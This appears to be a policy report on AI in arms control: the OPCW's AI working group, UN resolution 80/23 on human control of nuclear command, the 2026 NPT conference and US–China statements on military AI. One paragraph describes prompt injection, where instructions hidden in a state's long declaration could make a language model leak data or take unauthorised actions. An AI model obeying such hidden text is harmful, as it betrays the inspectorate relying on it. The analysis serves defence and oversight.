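They proposed remedies for their own industry instead. Universities could teach computing students about misuse, companies could agree on a code of conduct and control access to their models, and a hotline could let people report anyone designing poisons. These measures might deter a careless company or catch a malicious employee, but they would do little about a government that built its own generator. Such a government would have to be caught under the convention.

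## The chemical weapons inspectorate's study of AI, 2024 to 2026

In 2025 the OPCW had a group of 15 specialists study how AI could affect the Chemical Weapons Convention. In its final report, dated March 2026, the group warned that AI could help people design and make toxic chemicals with less expertise. But it did not conclude that the ban had weakened, and most of its 16 recommendations concern how the OPCW and its members could use AI.

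### A review without experiments

Fernando Arias, the OPCW's director-general, announced the Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence in July 2024, three months after consulting ten outside experts. Its mandate covered all of 2025. Arias asked it to assess AI's effect on the convention and to identify risks and opportunities in six technical areas, from planning chemical syntheses to training inspectors. According to the OPCW, the members came from 14 countries and included academics, an Austrian army officer and employees of technology companies. They met three times in person, heard 26 presentations and agreed on their recommendations by consensus.

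The group reviewed published research and reported no experiments of its own. Its main example of misuse in chemical design was the drug company's experiment with a molecule generator. Its support for premise C1, that AI makes toxic chemicals easier to design, is therefore expert opinion based partly on evidence that was already well known. One member worked for Google DeepMind and another for Chemical.AI, which makes software for planning chemical syntheses. They brought technical knowledge, but stricter controls on such software could affect their employers.

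In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, slides presenting the group's results, Hotchkiss and Mousannif stress that human control must remain central and that AI should add to expertise rather than replace it. They leave political considerations to the director-general and the member states. The group does not recommend amending the convention or giving inspectors new legal powers.

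The group also used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to combine members' contributions into draft text for its report, which people then reviewed. The glossary, also prepared with AI, wrongly defines a large language model as a program that imitates human experts by using "knowledge bases and inference rules". That describes an expert system, an older kind of AI that follows rules written by people. It isn't clear whether a person or the software made the mistake, but nobody corrected it before publication.

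### Could inspectors notice a weapon designed on a computer?

The OPCW's group wrote that AI can now help with parts of a weapons chemist's work, such as finding a way to make a molecule and choosing the reaction conditions. It also examined two kinds of automated laboratory. Cloud laboratories carry out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. The group cited RAND researchers who had identified 15 organisations that run such laboratories. In a self-driving laboratory, software also decides which experiment to do next.

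A customer with design software and access to a cloud laboratory could in principle order a complex molecule without handling any ingredients or equipment. The group concluded that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment might then give incomplete information. This supports premise C3, that inspectors watch materials and plants rather than models. But a cloud laboratory still has to buy the ingredients, and its operator can keep a record of the customer's requests. A would-be poisoner would have to deceive the operator as well as the authorities. Software that people can download and run privately is harder to monitor, because no company sees what they ask it.

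The group recommended that the OPCW draw up a list of warning signs for national authorities, which might include:

- unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms;
- the use of anonymous connections for sensitive queries;
- rapid work on new precursors without a clear commercial or scientific reason;
- buying or making toxic chemicals without a legitimate purpose.

Most of these could have an innocent explanation. A pesticide company, for example, might study many toxic molecules and hide its queries from competitors. The companies that run the platforms hold the query records, and the group did not propose giving the OPCW a right to see them. It recommended instead that the OPCW keep a list of companies offering such software and encourage them to adopt safeguards. These could include identity checks, filters for dangerous requests and tests of a model before its release.

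If a government designed an unlisted nerve agent on its own computers, inspectors would have no way to observe the design work. They might notice purchases of scheduled ingredients, but AI could help the government find a way to make the agent without them. The government would not declare the laboratory that made the agent, and inspectors might have no evidence until someone sent them a soil or blood sample after an attack. Much of this was already true of the Novichok agents.

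C3 is therefore right about the design stage. But making the chemical still requires materials and a workplace, which inspectors could find.

Premise C4, that the ban weakens, is harder to support. The prohibition covers as much as it did before. AI may make cheating easier to hide and let more people attempt it, as the group feared, but the group did not measure either effect. It also gave no evidence that AI had made member states less confident that others were complying.

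The same tools could help the OPCW find gaps in the controls before a violator does. The group recommended using AI to map chemicals that resemble known agents, thousands of which might be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls, and to look for ways to make agents from unscheduled ingredients. The OPCW could then prepare its detectors and suggest additions to the schedules. But anyone who stole the map could also use it to find these chemicals, and the recommendation does not specify who may see it.

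### Checking declarations and trade

Members' declarations are probably the most practical place for the OPCW to start using AI. About 90 members submit them, and nearly a third of those use non-standard formats, including handwriting. A declaration may run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages, in any of six languages, and staff enter the data from non-standard ones by hand. The system that the OPCW's group proposed would work roughly as follows:

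1. Software converts each declaration into searchable text and translates it into English, while the OPCW keeps the original unchanged.
2. The software extracts the relevant details into a database.
3. An expert compares the record with the original and corrects or approves it.
4. Software looks for anomalies, such as a sudden change from earlier years, and an analyst investigates them.

A mistake in an early step can later make a truthful member state appear to have hidden something. A program might read 10 tonnes as 100, for example, or fail to recognise two names for the same chemical. The group therefore wanted a log of who had checked and approved each record. But a log can't show how carefully the expert looked, and someone approving the last of 2,000 pages may trust the program's output too readily.

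The same database could also help check trade declarations. If one member declares exporting 100 tonnes of a scheduled chemical and its customer declares importing 60, a program can flag the difference immediately. The missing 40 tonnes might have gone to a weapons program, or might still have been at sea on 31 December. The comparison would not catch two governments that agreed to report the same false figure. It would also miss unscheduled chemicals, which anyone trying to avoid detection would prefer.

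The group warned about malicious instructions that cause a language model to leak information or take unauthorised actions. A government could in principle hide such an instruction in a long declaration that the software reads. The group wanted to run the system on computers with no outside connection, which would make leaks harder, but the OPCW would still have to stop the model from following the instruction.

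### Images, samples and reports of use

The group had modest plans for satellite images, which software could use to assess the terrain around a site and whether inspectors can reach it. AI could also interpret readings from drone sensors, which might warn inspectors of toxic gas before they approach. Neither use would reveal a secret weapons plant. From above, a building where chemists make nerve agent may look like one where they make pesticide, and developers would have few confirmed weapons plants to use in training a program.

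A more ambitious use of AI is to identify unknown samples. A laboratory measures a sample's spectrum, a pattern characteristic of the molecule, and searches for a match in a library of known substances. A newly designed agent would not be in the library. AI can predict the spectra of molecules that nobody has made, so that chemists can add these spectra to the library. It can also suggest what a molecule might be from its measured spectrum.

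The OPCW's group hoped that predicted spectra would extend coverage from thousands of known compounds to millions of hypothetical ones. But a larger library also produces more accidental matches. Suppose, using invented figures, that each wrong entry has a one-in-100,000 chance of looking like a match. The expected number of false matches is the size of the library multiplied by that chance:

10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1

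10,000,000 × 0.00001 = 100

A search of the smaller library would produce a false match about one time in ten. A search of the larger one would produce about 100 false matches, and errors in the predicted spectra might cause it to miss the correct molecule. Chemists could shorten the list with a second technique that measures a different property, then make the most likely molecule and compare it with the sample. AI would help them choose which molecule to make, but they would still need the physical comparison.

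Predictions of toxicity have similar limits. The group cited a 2018 study in which software averaged 87% accuracy across nine toxicity tests, while the animal tests were only 81% reproducible. The software's accuracy is impressive for routine safety checks but less reassuring for new nerve agents. The group found little public information even on the agents added to Schedule 1 in 2020.

To corroborate a report that chemical weapons were used, investigators need samples, a record of who has handled them, witness statements, and images whose origin they can establish. AI could help them interpret a sample in which an agent has broken down and mixed with other substances, or search large numbers of online posts. AI can also help train investigators. The University of Vienna and a foundation called SAFE have developed simulated witnesses that may give wrong answers if a trainee questions them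 aggressively. None of these tools would establish who released a chemical, and a program that recognises gas canisters in videos might also recognise one in a fabricated video.

| Task | Data needed | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking declarations | Accurate records covering many years | An honest member has to answer a suspicion | A false declaration stays on file |
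| Comparing trade records | Both partners' figures, with dates and chemical names | Two members have a needless dispute | Ingredients reach a weapons program |
| Reading images and drone sensors | Recent images, and sensors tested in similar conditions | Inspectors delay or cancel a visit | Inspectors walk into danger |
| Identifying a sample | Verified spectra and reference samples | An innocent government faces an accusation | A new agent goes unrecognised |
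| Corroborating use | Samples, testimony and images of known origin | An innocent army gets the blame | The attackers escape it |

### The AI Research Challenge

The OPCW launched its AI Research Challenge in 2024 and chose four projects on identifying chemicals and tracing their origins. A team at the University of Alberta in Canada is developing language models for chemistry that predict new toxic compounds. *Developing AI-powered chemical language models to predict novel toxic compounds* (2025) describes the intended result as a reference library for recognising known and unknown agents. If the library works, it could help close the gap in today's libraries, though accidental matches would be a problem.

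The four teams were due to submit their final reports by the end of 2025. In March 2026 the working group still said the results would inform later work, and it gave no accuracy figures for any of the projects. The challenge therefore does not yet show how well AI can do what the OPCW hopes it will.

### What governments and campaigners have said

Governments at the OPCW have debated sharing AI's benefits at least as much as preventing its misuse. In October 2024, the OPCW and Morocco held a conference in Rabat that drew 190 participants from 46 member states. OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) notes that the conference stressed access for all regions and help for developing countries.

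China co-organised the next large event, a four-day workshop in Shanghai in June 2025, under the theme "AI for Good and for All". The 39 participants, from 28 member states, recommended that the OPCW consider using AI in its own work and discussed the widening technological divide between countries. They also heard that drug-discovery software could help terrorists create toxic chemicals. The programme included a demonstration of an online tool that can chart ways to make known and unknown compounds. This kind of tool is useful to industry, but it also worried the working group.

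The workshop used China's system of AI governance as a case study. When the working group met in Shanghai that month, Dr Wu, one of its Chinese members, described China's laws, regulations and standards for generative AI (OPCW, 2025). China was thus presenting its domestic rules as an example to others while supporting wider access to the technology.

The American position is less clear. The United States and the European Union paid for the working group's activities, but funding a study does not commit a government to its recommendations. Paul Dean's published remarks at the OPCW in May 2024 did not mention AI. Joanna Roper, Britain's ambassador to the organisation, was more explicit, welcoming emerging technologies as a way to support non-proliferation and saying Britain was backing the research challenge.

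According to OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), 157 members attended the annual conference in The Hague that November. They did not yet have the working group's final report, because the group's mandate still had a month to run. At the conference, China complained that growing politicisation and division were challenging the tradition of deciding by consensus, according to Xinhua's *China calls for multilateralism in ban on chemical weapons* (2025). The complaint was general, but the same distrust could make it harder for members to agree on how inspectors should use AI.

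Two campaigners have pressed members to act sooner. In their *NGO Statement* to the 2024 conference, Roul and Kiyaei (2024) called for "proactive measures" against AI-driven threats under the convention. They thought AI could improve verification, but warned of risks in both civilian and military uses. A year later, Kiyaei and Roul (2025) repeated the call in almost the same words in *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons*. In the meantime, the OPCW had begun its study.

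### Inspecting nuclear and biological programs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, was the model for much of the system for declarations. According to the OPCW's group, the IAEA has begun developing AI tools that digitise countries' reports and extract information from them. The tools run offline and preserve each report as submitted, and people make the decisions. A confidence score helps staff find discrepancies. The agency also has its own chatbot for tasks such as translating and summarising documents.

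The IAEA's methods may be more useful to the OPCW for handling paperwork than for detecting weapons. Nuclear inspectors can compare the uranium or plutonium a country reports with what they measure, so an unexplained shortage is itself a warning. But chemical inspectors may find exactly the declared quantity of a chemical and still not know what the chemical is for.

Donald Trump made a more ambitious proposal in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. That convention has no inspectorate, and the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections in 2001. In testimony to the Senate in March 2026, DiNanno still described the system as something the president wanted.

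Such a system would have much less to work with than the OPCW. Governments exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, but no international inspectors check them. A program could search scientific papers, purchases and satellite images for signs of secret weapons work. It might find a laboratory buying equipment that can make either vaccines or weapons, but international inspectors would have no right to go there and find out which it was making.

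### Would states accept a finding they cannot inspect?

Governments already dispute evidence that people can examine, as Russia did with the video of a tear gas attack in Ukraine. They would find an AI result easier to reject. If a program compared all members' declarations and flagged one member's as suspicious, the accused government would want to know why, and others would want to check the result. But the OPCW has to keep members' confidential data secret, so no government could repeat the whole analysis. Even the OPCW's staff might struggle to explain the result if it came from a complex model.

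Publishing the software would help governments check how it works, but it would also let a dishonest government test false declarations until one passed. The OPCW's group saw a similar danger in laboratories. Someone who knew how an identification program behaved might design a toxic molecule it would classify as harmless. The OPCW would therefore have to give members enough information to trust the software without helping anyone get around it.

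The inspectorate could avoid much of this problem by treating an AI result only as a reason to look for other evidence. If a program flags the missing 40 tonnes, an official can show both governments the two figures and ask for the shipping documents. If it suggests a structure for an unknown agent, two laboratories can separately compare the sample with a reference. Governments could still dispute the documents or the chemistry, but they would not have to trust the program.

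Software would still influence which members had to answer questions, and a government that received many questions might suspect bias even if each was reasonable. The OPCW could also check some declarations at random and publish how often the program's warnings proved false. The working group wanted the OPCW to tell members fully how it uses AI, and to pair members that have advanced AI skills with those that have few. Otherwise, many governments would have to rely on a more advanced country, possibly a rival, to tell them whether the system was treating them fairly.

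## The UN resolution on AI in nuclear command and the 2026 NPT conference

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly made its first attempt to set a standard for AI in nuclear command systems, demanding that humans keep control of those systems. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution, though seven have promised human control in some form. Outsiders cannot check how these states use AI in their command systems, whereas inspectors can visit declared chemical plants. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) met in New York in spring 2026 and failed to agree on a final document, but there is no sign that AI was the reason.

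### What the General Assembly asked for

Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs, the part of a UN resolution that contains its requests and decisions. In them the Assembly:

- demands that, until nuclear weapons are gone, humans keep "control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), including any systems that use AI;
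- urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies that affirm this principle, put it into practice and rule out systems that start decisions on nuclear use by themselves;
- stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states could work out in UN disarmament bodies or at meetings of treaty members;
- puts the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

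The resolution is not binding, so "demands" is a strong verb for it. The Assembly did not ask governments to keep AI out of NC3, and it made reporting on their own measures voluntary and "without prejudice to national security". The scope of the second paragraph is also unclear, because "nuclear-weapon States" means only five countries under the NPT. India, which is outside the treaty, calls itself "a responsible nuclear weapons state", according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of a debate held the day before the committee voted.

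The first paragraph goes further than some national promises. In November 2024 the United States and China affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Assembly wants human control over all of NC3, including software that filters sensor readings faster than any officer could approve them. A government that took the paragraph literally might conclude that its existing automation already fell short.

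In the preamble, the Assembly quotes the US–China statement and then the fuller pledge by France and Britain, which covers actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision. It does not mention that the United States made that pledge with them in 2022.

### How the nine voted

Mexico began consultations on the resolution in July 2025. The draft appeared on 16 October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as co-sponsors, according to the UN General Assembly's record. Bolivia and Brazil were among the countries that joined later. The First Committee, in which all UN members debate disarmament, voted on 31 October. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, dates the vote to 6 November, but delegations were already explaining their votes by 3 November. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December.

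The United States, Britain, France and Russia all asked for recorded votes. The counts below give votes for, votes against and abstentions, and come from *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

| Text | Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Whole resolution | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |
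| Preamble paragraph on AI's technical flaws | 94–8–47 | 104–7–47 |
| Paragraph placing the subject on the next agenda | 101–7–43 | 104–8–44 |

About three-fifths of the UN's 193 members supported the resolution, and 22 did not vote. States voted separately on only two paragraphs, and neither contained the demand for human control, so the record cannot show whether a government that rejected the resolution would have accepted that demand by itself.

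No nuclear-armed state voted in favour of the resolution. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists nine votes against, from six nuclear-armed states and from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists China, India and Pakistan among the states that abstained. The national positions in the next table come mainly from the Arms Control Association.

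| State | Vote on 80/23 | Public position on human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions (2026) |
| Russia | Against | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" (2026) |
| France | Against | Human control and involvement for all critical actions (2022, cited again in 2026) |
| United Kingdom | Against | The same pledge as France, and human political control "at all times" (2022) |
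| Israel | Against | No promise, according to Jensen and colleagues |
| North Korea | Against | No promise, according to Jensen and colleagues |
| China | Abstained | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) |
| India | Abstained | Decisions on nuclear weapons will remain under human control (2026) |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Supports human control over decisions on use and urges others to endorse it |

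India made its promise after the vote, in a speech by its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 24 February 2026. Published versions of the promise differ. The Arms Control Association quotes him as saying that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" will remain under human control, which could include decisions about targets or alert levels. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, quotes a promise that covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

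### The American, British and French objection

The three Western nuclear powers explained their votes together in France's *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025). They opened by affirming their commitment to the NPT and their hope that the 2026 conference would succeed. RSIS reports that they could not support the resolution because it did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3.

They had a point, because the resolution mentions the opportunities that AI offers for disarmament, such as better verification, but not the possibility that it could improve missile warning. Other governments made much the same complaint but did not vote against the resolution. Australia, a close US ally, wanted "more balance" and voted in favour. Switzerland also voted in favour, although it thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the United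 Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities. A lack of balance is therefore a believable reason for disliking the resolution, but it does not explain why the Western three voted against it.

The United States also submitted its own statement, *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025), which covers several nuclear resolutions but not this one. It argued that the obstacle to disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements" but the failure of China and Russia to engage in meaningful arms control. It also asked for votes on the annual nuclear resolutions only every two or three years, so a new item on the Assembly's agenda ran counter to what it wanted.

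Washington was more explicit about a second resolution, on military AI in general. The Assembly adopted it on the same day by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and planned informal talks in Geneva. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024 but now voted against, warning of a step towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology, as Klare reported. A few days before the committee's nuclear votes, the United States had told it in the *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) that AI would "improve international stability".

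These statements suggest that the Trump administration accepted human control as American policy but voted against 80/23 because it did not want the UN to develop rules for AI, least of all in nuclear forces. This is an inference, because the warning about global governance concerned the other resolution. Still, the administration repeated the American pledge within six months of the vote, so it is hard to read the vote as a retreat from that pledge.

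France and Britain fit this explanation less well. They neither opposed nor abstained on the general resolution, so they seem to have objected to this text, or to the Assembly discussing their nuclear command systems, rather than to UN talks on military AI as such.

### Russia's objection, and the three abstentions

Before the committee voted, Russia's delegate called it "counterproductive" to separate the nuclear side of AI from the rest of strategic stability, and wanted any discussion to take place mainly among states that have nuclear weapons. He also argued that the initiative was "clearly premature" because governments had not agreed on what AI or human control meant. Without agreed terms, he said, any commitments would be "speculative in nature" and open to different interpretations.

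The point about definitions is serious, since "human control" could mean checking each warning or only approving the final order. Switzerland, which supported the resolution, also thought it neglected what is specific to controlling nuclear weapons. Russia objects to undefined terms selectively. In comments to the UN in December 2024, it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. Yet in its 2026 report to the NPT conference, it promises that human judgement will play "a decisive role", which is no easier to define.

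The reasons for the three abstentions are less well documented. RSIS describes China's reasons as similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states, but Russia's reasons differed from those of the three Western states. China's arms control white paper, published that November, called for all "relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. Pakistan argued that the resolution missed risks from AI outside NC3 and overlooked differences in how states manage their command systems and what they disclose about them. The first objection has merit, since using AI to search for hidden missiles falls outside NC3.

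Ballawar, a former Indian official writing in a personal capacity, thinks India abstained because the text did not fully reflect the security concerns of nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. This is plausible because India often asks for rules that apply equally to everyone, but it is not the government's explanation.

### Could better wording have won their votes?

The sponsors could have met some of the objections by redrafting the resolution. They could have added a sentence on AI in early warning, or defined human control as a person's approval of any launch order. They could also have rewritten the paragraph on AI's technical flaws. Switzerland, which abstained on that paragraph, thought its reference to "malfunction, exploitation or intrusion" confused general digital risks with AI-specific ones and might wrongly imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

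A government that did not want the Assembly to deal with the subject at all would have objected to any wording. Russia's preference for talks among nuclear-armed states is an objection of this kind, and the American remarks about conferences and global governance suggest a similar one. The separate vote on the agenda paragraph shows opposition to another debate, because that paragraph makes no claim about AI and contains no definition to dispute. Eight states voted against it, and 44 abstained.

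The sponsors had already softened the text. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the draft had lost much of its ambition during the consultations, and complained that the nuclear-weapon states had still chosen "to turn their back". It also disliked the word "possible" in the title because it considered the risks real. Mexico thus gave up a stronger text without winning over any nuclear-armed state. Similarly, the United States had removed the nuclear sentence from its Political Declaration in 2023 without winning over China.

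### The case that Mexico made

UN rules do not let sponsors explain their votes on their own drafts, so Mexico had to make its case when it introduced the resolution on 30 October. It pointed out that the text had no implications for the UN budget and set up no new mechanism or process. The United States opposed a proposed group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament because of its cost, a common complaint that it could not make against this resolution.

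Mexico's delegate told those who considered the debate premature that it was "imperative" for the Assembly to begin, because failing to do so could lead to catastrophe. Russia wanted agreed definitions before any commitments, while the sponsors hoped that talks would produce the common understandings. The sponsors have the stronger argument, since governments are unlikely to agree on a definition they never discuss. But Russia was right that a debate among all UN members would not settle the definitions, because only the nuclear-armed states know how their systems work.

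Some of the resolution's supporters also worried that demanding human control might seem to imply that nuclear weapons are acceptable as long as people control them. Zimbabwe (2025) said it had voted in favour, but "not as a license" for anyone to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The sponsors addressed this concern by repeating in the text that their demands applied "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

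### AI at the NPT conference

The NPT's members hold a conference roughly every five years to review how the treaty is working. The conference traditionally adopts its final document by consensus, so one government can block it. The eleventh conference ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026.

In its national report to the conference, the United States promised that a human would stay "in the loop" in all cases, both in informing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use and in executing them. The Biden administration's 2022 version had covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing such decisions. The new wording allows no exceptions and no longer limits the promise to critical actions. But it also no longer refers to each action, so a government might claim to have met it if one person saw the software's assessment at some point before the president did. It does not specify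 who that person would be or what they would have to check. The resolution that Washington had opposed urges states both to affirm human control and to put it into practice, but the new wording only affirms it.

France's report cited its 2022 pledge in a section on control over nuclear weapons. Including Russia's promise, at least three of the five nuclear-weapon states had addressed human control in their reports, but they did not turn these promises into a joint rule. In July, two months after the conference, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice.

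States without nuclear weapons had already raised concerns about AI at the 2025 preparatory meeting, which Schiff and Ashtakala (2026) describe in *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*. Thailand warned that AI in nuclear command risked "catastrophic escalation", Brazil thought it would raise the chance of nuclear use, and Kazakhstan warned of miscalculation and misuse. The Stockholm Initiative, a group of states that promotes practical steps towards disarmament, contributed a working paper on how new technology could help to verify it.

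Schiff and Ashtakala wanted the 2026 conference to spend more time on such benefits. They proposed a technical dialogue on AI in verification and a centre to train nuclear power operators in developing countries to use AI. They hoped that such practical projects could ease the treaty's long-standing disputes. But verification is itself disputed. Russia also opposed the UN group of experts on verification because it saw no point in designing verification tools before anyone had negotiated a treaty to verify.

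The language on AI in earlier drafts was mild. In 2022, the draft final document called on states to "intensify" regular dialogue on what new technologies meant for nuclear risks. That conference also ended without agreement. Austria later told the First Committee that its progress on nuclear risks had been lost because of disagreements on unrelated matters. A call for more dialogue is unlikely to make a conference fail, because it commits states to nothing.

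The quarrels of 2026 began on the first morning, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026). The United States, which was at war with Iran, objected to Iran's election as one of the conference's vice-presidents. Its delegation reportedly wanted to force a vote that could have stopped the conference before it started, but other governments persuaded it merely to dissociate itself from the decision. Over the following days delegates argued about:

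- Iran's nuclear program and the American and Israeli attacks on the country;
- China's growing arsenal, and an American claim that it had secretly tested a small nuclear weapon;
- France's decision to increase its stockpile;
- Russia's war in Ukraine;
- the American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe.

The group's editor, Ray Acheson, campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons and harshly criticises all the nuclear-armed states. Acheson's editorial on the first week does not mention AI, although researchers held a side event on AI, sensors and missile defence on 5 May. The editorial was published on 2 May, so a later dispute over AI wording in the drafts is possible. But the conference had plenty of other things to disagree about, and there is no evidence that AI contributed to its failure.

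### Does the duty to disarm cover software?

Article VI of the NPT requires parties to pursue negotiations on "effective measures relating to cessation of the nuclear arms race" as well as on disarmament, and it does not limit those measures to missiles and warheads. This qualifies premise N4, which is that treaties based on counting and inspecting objects do not cover software.

On a broad reading, this duty already covers AI when it drives the arms race. If one country develops software that finds another's missile trucks, for example, the second might build 200 more missiles in response. An agreement to restrict such searches would help to end that race, so it seems to be the sort of measure Article VI calls for. Supporters can add that the NPT has nearly universal membership and regular meetings, and that the General Assembly named meetings of treaty members as a place to discuss human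 control.

The broad reading works less well for software that might cause a war by mistake. An agreement that an officer must check every missile warning would make a crisis safer, but it would not remove a warhead or slow the building of new ones. Even the sponsors of 80/23 distinguished risk reduction from disarmament, stating in the preamble that measures to reduce nuclear risks "are not a substitute for nuclear disarmament". Governments also disagree about what counts as an effective measure. France, for instance, denies that the treaty banning nuclear weapons is one.

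There is also a practical argument for a separate agreement. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are outside the NPT, so Article VI does not bind them, however broadly others read it. A separate agreement could include all nine nuclear-armed states, or start with two or three of them. It would also avoid tying AI to a conference that can fail because of Iran or Ukraine. But it might favour the nuclear-armed states too much. Russia already wants to keep the subject among them, and the other NPT members would lose what influence they have.

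N4 holds on either reading. The NPT's duty to negotiate does not itself restrict software, so until negotiations produce a rule that does, a government can put any program into its warning system without breaching the treaty. The treaty's inspectors would not find out, because they have no access to command centres. A separate agreement is the more realistic way to cover all nine nuclear-armed states, but it would need the consent of governments that did not vote for even a non-binding demand.

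## US–China statements on human control, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss military AI without waiting for the other nuclear-armed states. They have reached three understandings since 2024, none of them a treaty:

- In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents.
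- In November 2026, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement records this.

Each government would notice if the other stopped answering calls on the new channel, but probably not if the other let a machine make a military decision.

### One sentence about nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Six months earlier, a US official had publicly asked China and Russia to make such a statement. Russia had not joined the US–China statement. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute later called the statement an important point of convergence, even though both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to *US, China security experts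 propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

Both governments could integrate AI in this way and still comply with the sentence, because it covers only the final decision. The two leaders affirmed a "need" but did not promise to do anything or define control. Since national leaders already decide whether to launch, neither country had to change its practice.

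If the United States or China gave a machine the power to launch nuclear weapons, the other would probably learn of it only from a spy or a defector.

### A dialogue and a channel for incidents

Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to an essay in War on the Rocks (2026).

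The two governments published separate accounts of the summit. Both included a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet by November, and a channel for incidents. But the accounts differed in two ways:

- **The name.** The White House fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes, calls the technology "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term. It also reported that both countries had agreed to use the term. China's own list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), still uses "artificial intelligence". Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.
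- **Human control.** China's account of the leaders' meeting included the statement that "AI must be kept under human control". Xi had used similar words at the White House. Trump had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, as Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’* reported.

The difference in names could affect which incidents the channel would cover if it were ever needed. If an image classifier mistook a fuel tanker for a missile launcher, that would be an AI incident, but few people would call the classifier superintelligent. Trump treats the two terms as synonyms, so Washington may intend the channel to cover such cases.

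The White House did not specify which agencies would run the channel, according to the news site Arab48. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what notice each side would give. Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned AI agents that behave uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups. If such an agent belonged to a private company, the company would have to tell its own government before that government could warn the other.

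China also announced that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum was separate from the AI channel, so an officer dealing with an AI accident that looked like an attack might not know which line to use.

Both governments described their relationship as one of "strategic stability", a phrase they had adopted at a summit in Beijing that May. They seem to mean something much broader than the nuclear concept, so when the phrase appears in a summit text, the leaders may not have been discussing nuclear forces at all. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, concluded from the two governments' accounts of the May meeting that Washington was promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. In September the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the "respect" on which this relationship rests covers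 each country's sovereignty, social system and core interests, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, also quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

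The difference between these versions matters if, for example, a warship's computer detects an incoming missile and fires at it before any sailor can react. A rule requiring human involvement in "any" military decision would prohibit this, unless an officer switching the system on beforehand counts as involvement. A rule covering only "major" actions would probably allow it.

Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 sentence, which was only about nuclear weapons. But it sets a weaker requirement, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, as when an officer watches a program choose targets and never objects.

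VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Trump partly corroborated it, saying that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good and that both wanted regulations. Xi's remarks in September also make it plausible that he would agree to human involvement. But the wording comes from one American official in a television interview, and the two governments would have no common text to consult if they later disagreed about what they had promised.

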